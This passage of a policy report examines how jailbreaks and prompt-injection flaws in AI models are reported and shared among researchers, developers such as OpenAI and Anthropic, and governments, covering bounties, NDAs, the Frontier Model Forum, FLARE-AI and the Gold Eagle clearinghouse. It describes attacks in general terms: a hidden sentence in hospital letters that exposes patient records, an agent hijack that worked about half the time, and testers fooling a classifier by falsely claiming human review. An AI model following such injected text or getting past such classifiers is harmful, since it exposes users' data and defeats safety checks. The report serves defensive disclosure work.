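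The low rating still seems more likely to be right than the government's evident alarm. A shared scale would not have settled the argument in June, because the two sides disagreed about the property that the first axis measures, but it would have made clear which test to run. AISI already knew the model and could have tried Amazon's examples on other models that weekend if the order had not excluded it.

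The scale also leaves out the burden a fix places on defenders, which was Moussouris's main complaint. A CJS-0 finding led to a classifier that now interrupts ordinary programming more often. The scale would be of little use for the hidden sentence in the hospital letters, which exposes patient records without improving anyone's ability to hack.

Anthropic has asked for criticism of the scale and expects it to change. Anthropic's partners are helping to draft it but may not be using it, and no government appears to have adopted it.

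### What Anthropic promised to share

When the controls ended, Anthropic set out what it would do for the US government:

- give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, along with the safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing
- investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and notify "appropriate government counterparts"
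- share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them
- provide its reports on attackers before it publishes them
- take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the executive order of 2 June, number 14409
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing

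The company also opened a reporting programme for outside researchers who find jailbreaks.

None of these commitments mentions an allied government. Anthropic hopes the arrangement might start a template for global coordination, but it did not promise to notify AISI or the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, of a serious jailbreak. AISI and ENISA might hear of one if Anthropic chose to tell them or if the US government passed the warning on. The June order exposed a weakness in relying on the US government, because the agencies that receive the warning may also decide to cut allies off.

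On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI to test, although it had given the model to similar American bodies. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision, so it is unclear whether the US government was involved. OpenAI, by contrast, had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

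ENISA began testing Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations, but it did not have Mythos 5.1 either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In June, AISI had taken only a few hours to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. If Mythos 5.1 had a similar weakness, AISI could not have found it before the release.

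## How researchers and AI companies report model flaws to one another

Amazon could call US officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak, but most people who find a jailbreak have to use whatever channel the developer offers. Suppose a researcher in London finds a prompt that makes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) give advice on biological weapons. She wants all five companies to fix the problem and thinks the British government should know.

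### Which companies take the report

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Those run by AI companies mostly cover software flaws and exclude jailbreaks. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened to the public in March excludes jailbreaks, which go to private programmes. In July OpenAI (2026) made its private programme for biological jailbreaks permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Its bug bounty now offers more than three times as much, $172,000, for exceptional critical findings, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

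Anthropic has a similar private programme for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier bounty in which researchers attacked classifiers that the company had not yet deployed publicly. That is the best time to find a flaw, because no customer depends on the classifier yet.

The other three companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives, a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak worked, and Google does not promise to act on the form. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and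 got only an automated reply. FAR.AI later found SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 the easiest of four leading models to jailbreak, so the company may have the most to learn from outside reports even though its channel for receiving them is one of the weakest.

| Company | Where the jailbreak goes | What the researcher signs | Whom else she may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty, by application | A non-disclosure agreement | Nobody without OpenAI's consent |
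| Anthropic, for weapons such as biological ones | Private bounty, by application | A non-disclosure agreement | Nobody without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, for hacking with Fable 5 | Open programme, unpaid | No non-disclosure agreement | Other affected companies, and the public once she and Anthropic agree on timing |
| Google | Feedback button or legal form | Nothing | No bounty agreement restricts her |
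| Meta | No dedicated channel | Nothing | No bounty agreement restricts her |
| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | Nothing | No bounty agreement restricts her |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic has different terms for biological and hacking jailbreaks. Anthropic opened the hacking programme after the June order, when it badly needed to show that it took such reports seriously. The danger involved doesn't easily explain the difference, since a biological jailbreak is hardly less serious than a hacking one.

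A researcher takes some legal risk even if she has signed nothing, because trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's rules for users. Companies often promise not to sue people who report software flaws in good faith, but it is unclear whether that promise covers jailbreaks.

### How common these gaps are

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh studied 264 AI vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research company. They searched bug bounty platforms, the vendors' websites and the wider web for reporting policies, and found them for 168 vendors. The other 96, or 36%, had no public reporting channel.

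Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven of the policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them, while ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it. The researchers sorted the relevant passages by topic, and two of them independently coded a sample of 100 to check that they agreed. They also used archived pages to trace changes to the policies up to August 2025.

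The 36% figure overstates the problem among leading developers, because Gartner's lists include many companies that sell tools for analysing data or building applications. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel. But a hospital may well buy its letter-sorting system from one of the smaller companies, which would also need to hear about the hidden sentence.

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a fair description when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but instructions for making a weapon can harm other people. Meta excluded AI problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", a more practical objection, since a company can waste a lot of time on a report it cannot confirm.

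OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts prompt injections that hijack someone else's AI agent only if they work at least half the time. If the hospitals' model were an OpenAI agent, a hidden sentence that worked on one letter in ten would not qualify, but an attacker who sent ten letters would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent.

### Who judges the flaw, and who may hear of it

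The developer judges how serious a jailbreak is. In its GPT-5.5 bounty, OpenAI paid the full reward only for a single prompt that got answers to all five of its biology test questions without triggering moderation. This set a clear standard for winning the prize, but a prompt that got answers to only four questions could still be dangerous. Any smaller reward was at OpenAI's discretion.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies rate the severity of reported flaws against standards that researchers cannot see, and have a reason to rate it low because they advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and has contacts at others, but he finds that companies still dispute severity and set their own timetable for fixes. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published after the June order may help, but it covers only hacking.

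The risk of lawsuits gives companies another reason to be wary of these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. If so, companies may be safest not replying to unsolicited reports.

The non-disclosure agreements are the bigger obstacle to warning anyone else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. If the London researcher signs similar terms, it is unclear whether she may tell Anthropic that the same prompt works on Claude. She would also need OpenAI's consent to tell the British government.

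The order in which she reports therefore matters. If she first contacts the companies and officials that don't ask her to sign anything, she can warn them freely and apply to the bounties afterwards. But she might lose the $50,000 if OpenAI decided that the finding was no longer confidential, which gives her a financial reason to warn fewer people.

Companies have worked under looser terms. Until May 2026 Anthropic had a separate disclosure policy, mainly for software flaws. Anthropic (2026) told researchers who found a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each company, and said it would never try to stop them from doing so. Researchers could therefore warn an affected company such as OpenAI at once, but they had to wait for written notice from Anthropic before telling other third parties, such as a hospital.

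### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers can also pass a jailbreak to one another. The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
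- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and how they work
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, or to act on its own

If the London researcher reports only to OpenAI, the agreement lets OpenAI tell the other five members but does not require it to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive, all related to safety and security. For example, a company may use a shared jailbreak to test its own model or improve its safeguards. The list does not include passing a warning to a customer or a government.

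The evidence that members use the agreement comes almost entirely from the Forum. Before the signing, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, still found it unclear how the agreement was implemented and used. The Forum's update three months later, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, was more informative. Besides the exchange of jailbreak collections, it mentions that the Forum used the shared material to develop guidance and test questions for requests that could serve either research or an attack.

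In May 2026 the Forum said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether a report of a serious jailbreak reaches all six in a day or a month. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members to publish how much they use the channel. This seems a modest request, since a count would reveal nothing about any particular flaw.

The Forum has not announced any arrangement for reporting flaws to governments, and said in its May brief that it was still exploring the idea. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, also asked for clear guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export-control law. Eight days later the Commerce Department used export controls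 to bar foreigners from Fable 5, which probably made the export-control question a practical one for companies.

### The developers outside it

The Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, Mistral in France, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. In February the Forum said it planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies, but it does not seem to have named any since.

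SpaceXAI's absence probably matters most for jailbreaks. The company hosts Grok itself, so it could act quickly on a warning, and it is already subject to American law.

Deciding whether to warn the Chinese companies is harder. A jailbreak warning would do little good for their open-weight models, and under China's two-day reporting rule the company might have to pass it to the state. The case for warning them about a prompt injection is stronger, because hospitals outside China may run these models and the developer could help them with a safer version. The finder should still warn the hospitals first.

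### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

AI companies do not reliably pass reports on to one another, so a researcher who finds a flaw may have to contact each company herself. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, released in the summer of 2026, to let her do this with a single form.

Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and public databases of AI failures. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including the Frontier Model Forum, several of its members and CERT/CC.

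The form starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which questions come next. A yes to the third stops the normal process and shows advice on whom to contact, because even holding the evidence may be a crime. Only six fields are compulsory, but reporters can fill in up to 30, including details that developers say they need and rarely get, such as the exact model version and whether the reporter used it through a website or another company's product.

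FLARE-AI then produces a file that both people and computers can read. The researcher can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. When she names a model, the system suggests recipients. One option is CERT/CC, which could then coordinate the case as it does for software flaws.

In tests so far, security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and questions with no "unknown" option, and the developers fixed these problems. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes; its developers list this as future work.

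Sending a report to everyone at once is convenient but can spread a working attack further than necessary. The London researcher would do better to send the full prompt only to the five developers and CERT/CC, and a description without the prompt to everyone else. If she has already signed a bounty agreement, she may not be free to send either version.

### Two proposals for a clearinghouse

A clearinghouse collects reports of flaws, checks them and passes them to those who can fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent one for jailbreaks. It would take reports all year round, check submitters' identities, and have outside specialists judge severity by a common standard. It would then tell every affected developer and "relevant government entities" at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that developers support,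 and release figures on how many jailbreaks it received and how long fixes took.

Under the older proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), Congress would appoint a coordinator within the US government to receive reports, some of them compulsory, and pass the important ones to "defender" agencies responsible for each kind of danger. The paper was mainly concerned with what models can do, such as designing pathogens or breaking into computers, rather than with ways past their safeguards. In one example, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at hacking, and the government and the company use it to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure first. Jailbreaks would matter in this system because they can unlock such capabilities.

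#### Would a central store attract spies?

A file of jailbreaks that work on every leading model would be worth stealing. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own project, FLARE-AI, and reply that it keeps no central copy of reports. That protects FLARE-AI, but the copies held by recipients could still be stolen.

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe could not so easily avoid storing jailbreaks, because it would have to test them and might host shared collections for training classifiers. They call for secure hosting and identity checks. A stronger reply is that each company that runs a bounty already has such a store, and the Forum's members have been exchanging theirs, so a clearinghouse would add one more.

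How attractive a central clearinghouse for jailbreak reports would be to attackers depends heavily on how long it kept the working prompts. Suppose it received 100 serious jailbreaks a year and developers took 30 days to fix each one. It would hold about eight prompts at a time if it deleted each one after the fix, but 300 after three years if it kept them all. Attackers can often adapt old jailbreaks, so deleting them would be worth some inconvenience to researchers.

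The government coordinator in the 2024 proposal would also be an obvious target, and the loss of EternalBlue showed that American agencies cannot guarantee secrecy. But from a report that a certain model can find flaws in power-station software, a spy would learn which company to steal from, not how to do it. The government's own agencies may pose a more awkward problem, because one that learns early of a powerful hacking capability may want to use it for spying, as the NSA did with flaws in Windows.

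#### Do confidentiality agreements prevent harm?

A developer could argue that strict agreements keep dangerous prompts off the internet, and that any exception risks a leak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before a fix can do serious harm. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would also add exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers.

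They argue that harsh terms can also cause leaks, because some people who refuse to sign publish their jailbreaks on social media instead. Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked them why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". There is little evidence that capable people stay away, and most of it is critical comments on a technology forum. Some do take part, and prize money can draw others into public contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported a new contest in October with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

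There is a good case for keeping the prompt itself secret indefinitely, at least when the fix is only partial. The case for withholding it from another developer whose model has the same flaw is much weaker, because that developer's users stay exposed and an attacker who finds the prompt independently isn't bound by any confidentiality agreement.

O'Brien and colleagues would partly avoid the problem with a law requiring developers to report certain findings, so that the government would learn of them even when the researcher had promised silence. But the developer would first have to recognise the finding as serious, and outside researchers already complain about how developers make that judgement. Letting researchers report directly to the coordinator would be a useful check, provided their agreements allowed it.

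### Where the reports stop at a border

| Link | How far the information travels |
|---|---|
| Researcher to developer | Usually across borders, though some programmes exclude people in certain countries |
| Researcher to government | Nowhere, if she has signed a bounty agreement and the developer refuses consent |
| Developer to developer, through the Forum | To six American companies |
| Developer to government | To Washington, through voluntary channels; to allies only case by case |
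| FLARE-AI to CERT/CC | Across borders, since CERT/CC shares some reports with Japan, Finland and the Netherlands |
| Proposed independent clearinghouse | To "relevant" governments, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not name |
| Proposed US coordinator | To American agencies and companies, with allies dependent on separate arrangements |

Information from abroad reaches American companies fairly easily, but allied governments have no dependable way to get it from those companies. Through the Forum, the London researcher's jailbreak could reach Google DeepMind's engineers in the same city without anyone telling the UK AI Security Institute.

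The exception for governments that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want in bounty agreements would be the easiest fix, because each company could add it without waiting for a new institution. But if the exception let every researcher notify her own government, someone in Shanghai could send an unfixed jailbreak to China's industry ministry with the developer's permission. Limiting it to named agencies, such as AISI and its counterparts in other allied countries, would let a researcher in London warn her government without allowing reports to every government.

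## Government channels: Gold Eagle, the AI security institutes and the Paris Call

A government that receives a warning still has to pass it to the others. In 2026 the United States built a large channel for reports of software flaws, and a small group of countries and companies promised in Paris to share alerts about serious AI incidents. The government institutes that test AI models have older links with one another. None of these channels was designed mainly to warn an ally about a model flaw that has no fix yet.

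### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5. Two parts of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), affect who hears about flaws.

Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse would stop teams from searching the same code twice, look for flaws itself, and help write and distribute patches. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and the NSA.

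Section 3 of the order set up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", meaning AI models that are especially good at hacking. A developer can give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners with the government. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence.

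The NSA therefore helps shape a body that collects unfixed flaws, and may see the strongest models before most defenders do. It is also one of the main users of exploits. The order requires suitable limits on how the government uses and discloses the models it receives, but sets no such limits on the flaws that the clearinghouse collects. Contracts or classified rules may limit how the government uses and discloses those flaws.

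The NSA has a second way to learn about weaknesses in AI systems. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the agency's AI Security Center and others to help companies secure advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That work could include joint testing and sharing information.

The order does not mention allies. It directs US agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, but makes no similar offer to hospitals in allied countries. AISI could perhaps count as a trusted partner, since the order does not limit the term to Americans. The US government would then have a say in whether AISI got early access, and AISI might start testing a month after the NSA.

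### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

The administration launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was already receiving and prioritizing vulnerabilities. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it together, but the government did not say at launch which agency would manage it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

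The public descriptions suggest these steps:

1. Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a web platform that CERT/CC's parent institute at Carnegie Mellon University runs.
2. Software checks whether the report is plausible and whether somebody has already sent the same one.
3. A report that meets CISA's standards for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, and CERT/CC can then work with the product's maker.
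4. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to fix first, and the agencies send advice and patches to the organisations affected.

Jamison (2026) describes the third step in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* and adds that CISA wants Gold Eagle to supplement private efforts, not replace them. The clearinghouse will also search for flaws. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, a White House official said it would use closed models for this, including Anthropic's Mythos.

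#### Who can see an unfixed flaw

There is no public rule on which agencies or companies may read a report before a fix exists, or on whether NSA staff may. At the launch, an official said administrators were still building a way to share information about flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Cybersecurity Dive found that the government had not named the participating companies, though Anthropic had said it would join.

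It is just as unclear how the store would be protected technically. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) listed this among the questions the launch left open, along with how companies would join and what sharing rules they would have to follow.

The legal protection for companies is clearer but may not last. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share cyber threat information some protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulators (Wiley Rein, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026). An official told reporters that without the law, Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". A stopgap keeps the protections in force only until 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A longer renewal has stalled because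 Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

#### Model flaws and allies

Section 2(d) covers "software vulnerabilities", and CISA describes Gold Eagle as a tool for handling reports that people produce with AI. Neither description clearly includes flaws in AI models. The think tank FDD expects companies to share "model behavior" as well (*The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch*, 2026), but this is its own reading. The hidden sentence in the hospital letters might qualify because it exposes data, but a jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons probably would not.

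CERT/CC accepts reports about AI flaws regardless of what Gold Eagle covers, so a researcher could report the hidden sentence through VINCE, and CERT/CC could handle it as an ordinary case.

CERT/CC may also be the best route to allies, because it already shares some cases with foreign counterparts and nothing public bars it from sharing those that come through Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle's launch statement offers help to defenders in the US government and the private sector, but mentions no foreign government. The day after the launch, CISA and the NSA joined British, Dutch and Japanese agencies in publishing general guidance on how companies should deal with outside researchers, as Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* noted. The guidance did not give those agencies access to Gold Eagle's reports.

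#### The equities process

Neither the order nor the launch statement mentions the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. Read literally, the process's charter covers any new flaw that an agency learns of before it is public. This could include thousands of flaws reported by companies, far more than a board that meets monthly could consider.

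It would make sense to exempt flaws that outsiders report to get them fixed, as Britain's NCSC reportedly does. A company that feared its report might be used for spying would have good reason not to submit it.

Flaws that the clearinghouse discovers itself are a harder case, because no outsider would know if an agency asked it to withhold one. No public rule covers either situation. A promise by the clearinghouse to send every confirmed flaw to the product's maker would address the worst suspicions.

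### Criticism of Gold Eagle

For allies, the most important objection to Gold Eagle is that it creates a single store of vulnerabilities that attackers would want to steal. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris asks why a spy would hack a thousand organisations when one "bug jackpot" would do. The Congressional Research Service also warns that concentrating sensitive information in federal systems could attract attackers.

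Recent events support the concern. Moussouris points out that keys to CISA's accounts on Amazon's cloud service sat in a public code repository for six months. In November 2026, hackers broke into the Treasury bureau that investigates financial crime, and the bureau took systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). It had not disclosed what the hackers might have seen. The attack shows that the department leading the clearinghouse is a target, though nothing public connects it to Gold Eagle, whose reports arrive through a platform at Carnegie Mellon.

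However, CERT/CC has stored unfixed flaws for decades with few known leaks. The differences now are the number of flaws and how many organisations may want to see them.

Other critics doubt that Gold Eagle can do its job. Cybersecurity Dive interviewed several of them a month after the launch. Moussouris said that CERT/CC did not have enough analysts for a programme this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also said that the Treasury lacked the relationships with researchers and software makers that CERT/CC and CISA had built. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money in the 2027 budget to run the clearinghouse.

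Alex Stamos, a security executive, thought the government should rebuild CISA instead, since Congress had given that agency the job of coordinating warnings. Private groups had also started similar work. The Linux Foundation's Akrites and Athena, from the security company Chainguard, coordinate the handling of flaws in open-source software, and IBM and Red Hat have a project called Lightwell.

In *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026), security practitioners said that the bottleneck was fixing flaws rather than finding them. One noted that federal agencies were already missing deadlines for fixing flaws on CISA's list of more than 1,600 that attackers are known to have used.

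GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reported that CISA replied that it would adapt and build new tools around VINCE as the number of reports grew, and stressed that it was helping to run the clearinghouse. CISA's involvement partly answers the complaint about the Treasury's inexperience, but more software will not supply the people who have to write and install fixes.

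The government does not seem to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has received, confirmed or helped to fix, so the clearinghouse's record is hard to judge. Moussouris had urged measuring repair times from the start, so that people could later tell whether the programme had helped. In October the president announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. CISA had no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

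### How many flaws there are to handle

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives some idea of the load. By 22 May 2026, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic also used Claude Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. By the same date it had reported 530 serious flaws to the developers, who had fixed 75 of them. (The earlier figure of 97 fixes presumably includes less serious flaws.) Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some volunteer developers asked Anthropic to slow down.

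Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the open-source work. On 2 November it showed these totals for flaws of every severity, including those found by other Claude models:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to developers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by developers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

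About 88% of the reported flaws had no known patch, though Anthropic may have missed some fixes because developers do not always announce them. The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to developers without the outside review, so some of these may be false alarms.

Because so many flaws are unpatched, outsiders could find dozens of them even if the chance of rediscovering any one is small. Before AI systems searched code in bulk, RAND estimated that outsiders find 5.7% of secret flaws each year. At that rate, they would find about 64 of the 4,458 unpatched flaws within 90 days. At 17% a year, which may be more realistic for new flaws, they would find about 200. Many of the flaws they found would be minor.

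There is some direct evidence that others find the same flaws as Anthropic. VulnCheck, a security company, found that of the flaws Anthropic has made public, developers had patched 18 before Anthropic reported them. Presumably someone else had found most of those 18, or a developer had removed them by chance.

Ranking the flaws is also difficult. Among those rated by both Claude and the software's developers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the developers rated only 51.3% that way. A clearinghouse that relied on Claude's ratings would therefore send many unnecessary alerts, and an ally that received too many might start to ignore them.

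Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the public had to take Anthropic's word for the details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy". Anthropic's dashboard now includes a ledger of 7,349 entries, which addresses part of this complaint. For each flaw, the company publishes a hash, a short code produced by running the details through a mathematical function. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can run them through the same function and check that the codes match.

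Governments could use the same method to prove to one another when they discovered a flaw. But a hash cannot replace a warning, because it contains no information a hospital could use to protect itself.

### Which allies could use the model

Allied governments' known access to Mythos-class models has mostly been for testing.

| Date in 2026 | Known access |
|---|---|
| By 22 May | AISI has tested Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks |
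| Before 9 June | AISI tests Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ahead of their release |
| 12 June | The US export order cuts off all foreigners |
| 26 June | Foreign employees of selected American organisations can use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The US withdraws the order |
| September | ENISA starts testing Mythos 5; neither it nor AISI has had Mythos 5.1 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, the institute found. British officials learned from this how dangerous such a model could be, but testing alone does not fix a hospital's software.

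It is less clear which allied companies had access. Anthropic's May update named only American partners, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, and no complete list seems to be public. Anthropic planned to work with the US and allied governments to add more partners, but the June order came three weeks later.

People in allied countries still benefit when an American partner fixes a widely used product. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and British and American hospitals could install that version on the same day. Access matters more for software that only an allied country uses, such as a national health service's own records system, because American companies have little reason to search it for flaws.

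### Testing by the American and British institutes

Gold Eagle was built around software, but two government bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), look directly for flaws in AI models. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the standards agency NIST. In late 2024 the two bodies tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together and published joint reports, so their staff have experience sharing results about unreleased models.

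The AI security institutes' best-documented work on unfixed flaws concerned ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a web browser and other tools for a user. OpenAI described the work in September 2025. The institutes worked on different problems.

CAISI tested whether an outsider could take over the agent. In July 2025 it found two new security flaws and combined them with an attack that hijacked the model's behaviour. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI reporting it.

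The case involves both categories of flaw, because the attack needed weaknesses in ordinary code as well as a model that would follow a stranger's instructions. A team that tested only the code or only the model could have underestimated the danger, and a clearinghouse that accepts only software flaws would not receive information about the model's weakness.

Starting in May 2025, AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI gave it access that ordinary testers do not get, including prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models without some of their protections. In response, OpenAI changed the product, retrained classifiers and enforced its rules more strictly. It gave a repair time of one business day for the hijacking attack but gave none for these problems.

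About two months after the fix, OpenAI publicly described what CAISI's attack could achieve and roughly how it worked. It did not publish the working attack or AISI's jailbreaks. That level of detail seems sensible, because describing the general method warned other companies that make agents, while releasing a copy of the attack would mostly have helped people who wanted to adapt it.

It is unclear from the public account whether CAISI told AISI about the two flaws before OpenAI fixed them. An early warning would have made little difference, because OpenAI's fix protected British and American users at the same time. One would have mattered much more if CAISI had found the flaws in an open-weight agent that hospitals ran on their own machines.

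Some fixes take longer. Anthropic reported in the same month that government testers had fooled one of its classifiers by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the text, and that it had patched the weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards against the whole class of attack. During such a redesign, another institute could usefully check whether the jailbreak works on other companies' models.

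No public rule requires CAISI and AISI to tell each other about such a flaw. The two governments agreed in 2024 to share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, so they have a basis for doing so. Each institute also depends on developers for access, and may have promised those developers confidentiality. AISI can easily lose that access, as it did when Anthropic decided in September to release Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. If CAISI then found a flaw in the model, AISI could not readily confirm it or test a defence.

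### The wider network of institutes

Ten governments and institutions formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

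As the new name suggests, members mainly share methods of testing. In an exercise reported in July 2025, they tested in several languages how well AI agents resisted leaking sensitive information, committing fraud and helping with cyberattacks. They published what they learned about running such tests. These lessons help smaller institutes find flaws, and might stop them from dismissing an attack that works only in Korean or Swahili.

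The network does not appear to have published any procedure for urgent warnings, such as a secure channel, an embargo agreement or a list of after-hours contacts. Members can still contact one another privately, and people who have run tests together are more likely to do so.

The network's membership also differs from that of the intelligence alliances. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes but was not a founding member of the network. Kenya and Singapore were founding members but are not in the Five Eyes, so a US official could not simply send a classified flaw to everyone in the network. An unclassified description of a defence would be much easier to circulate, and in the hidden-sentence example it would be enough to protect the hospitals.

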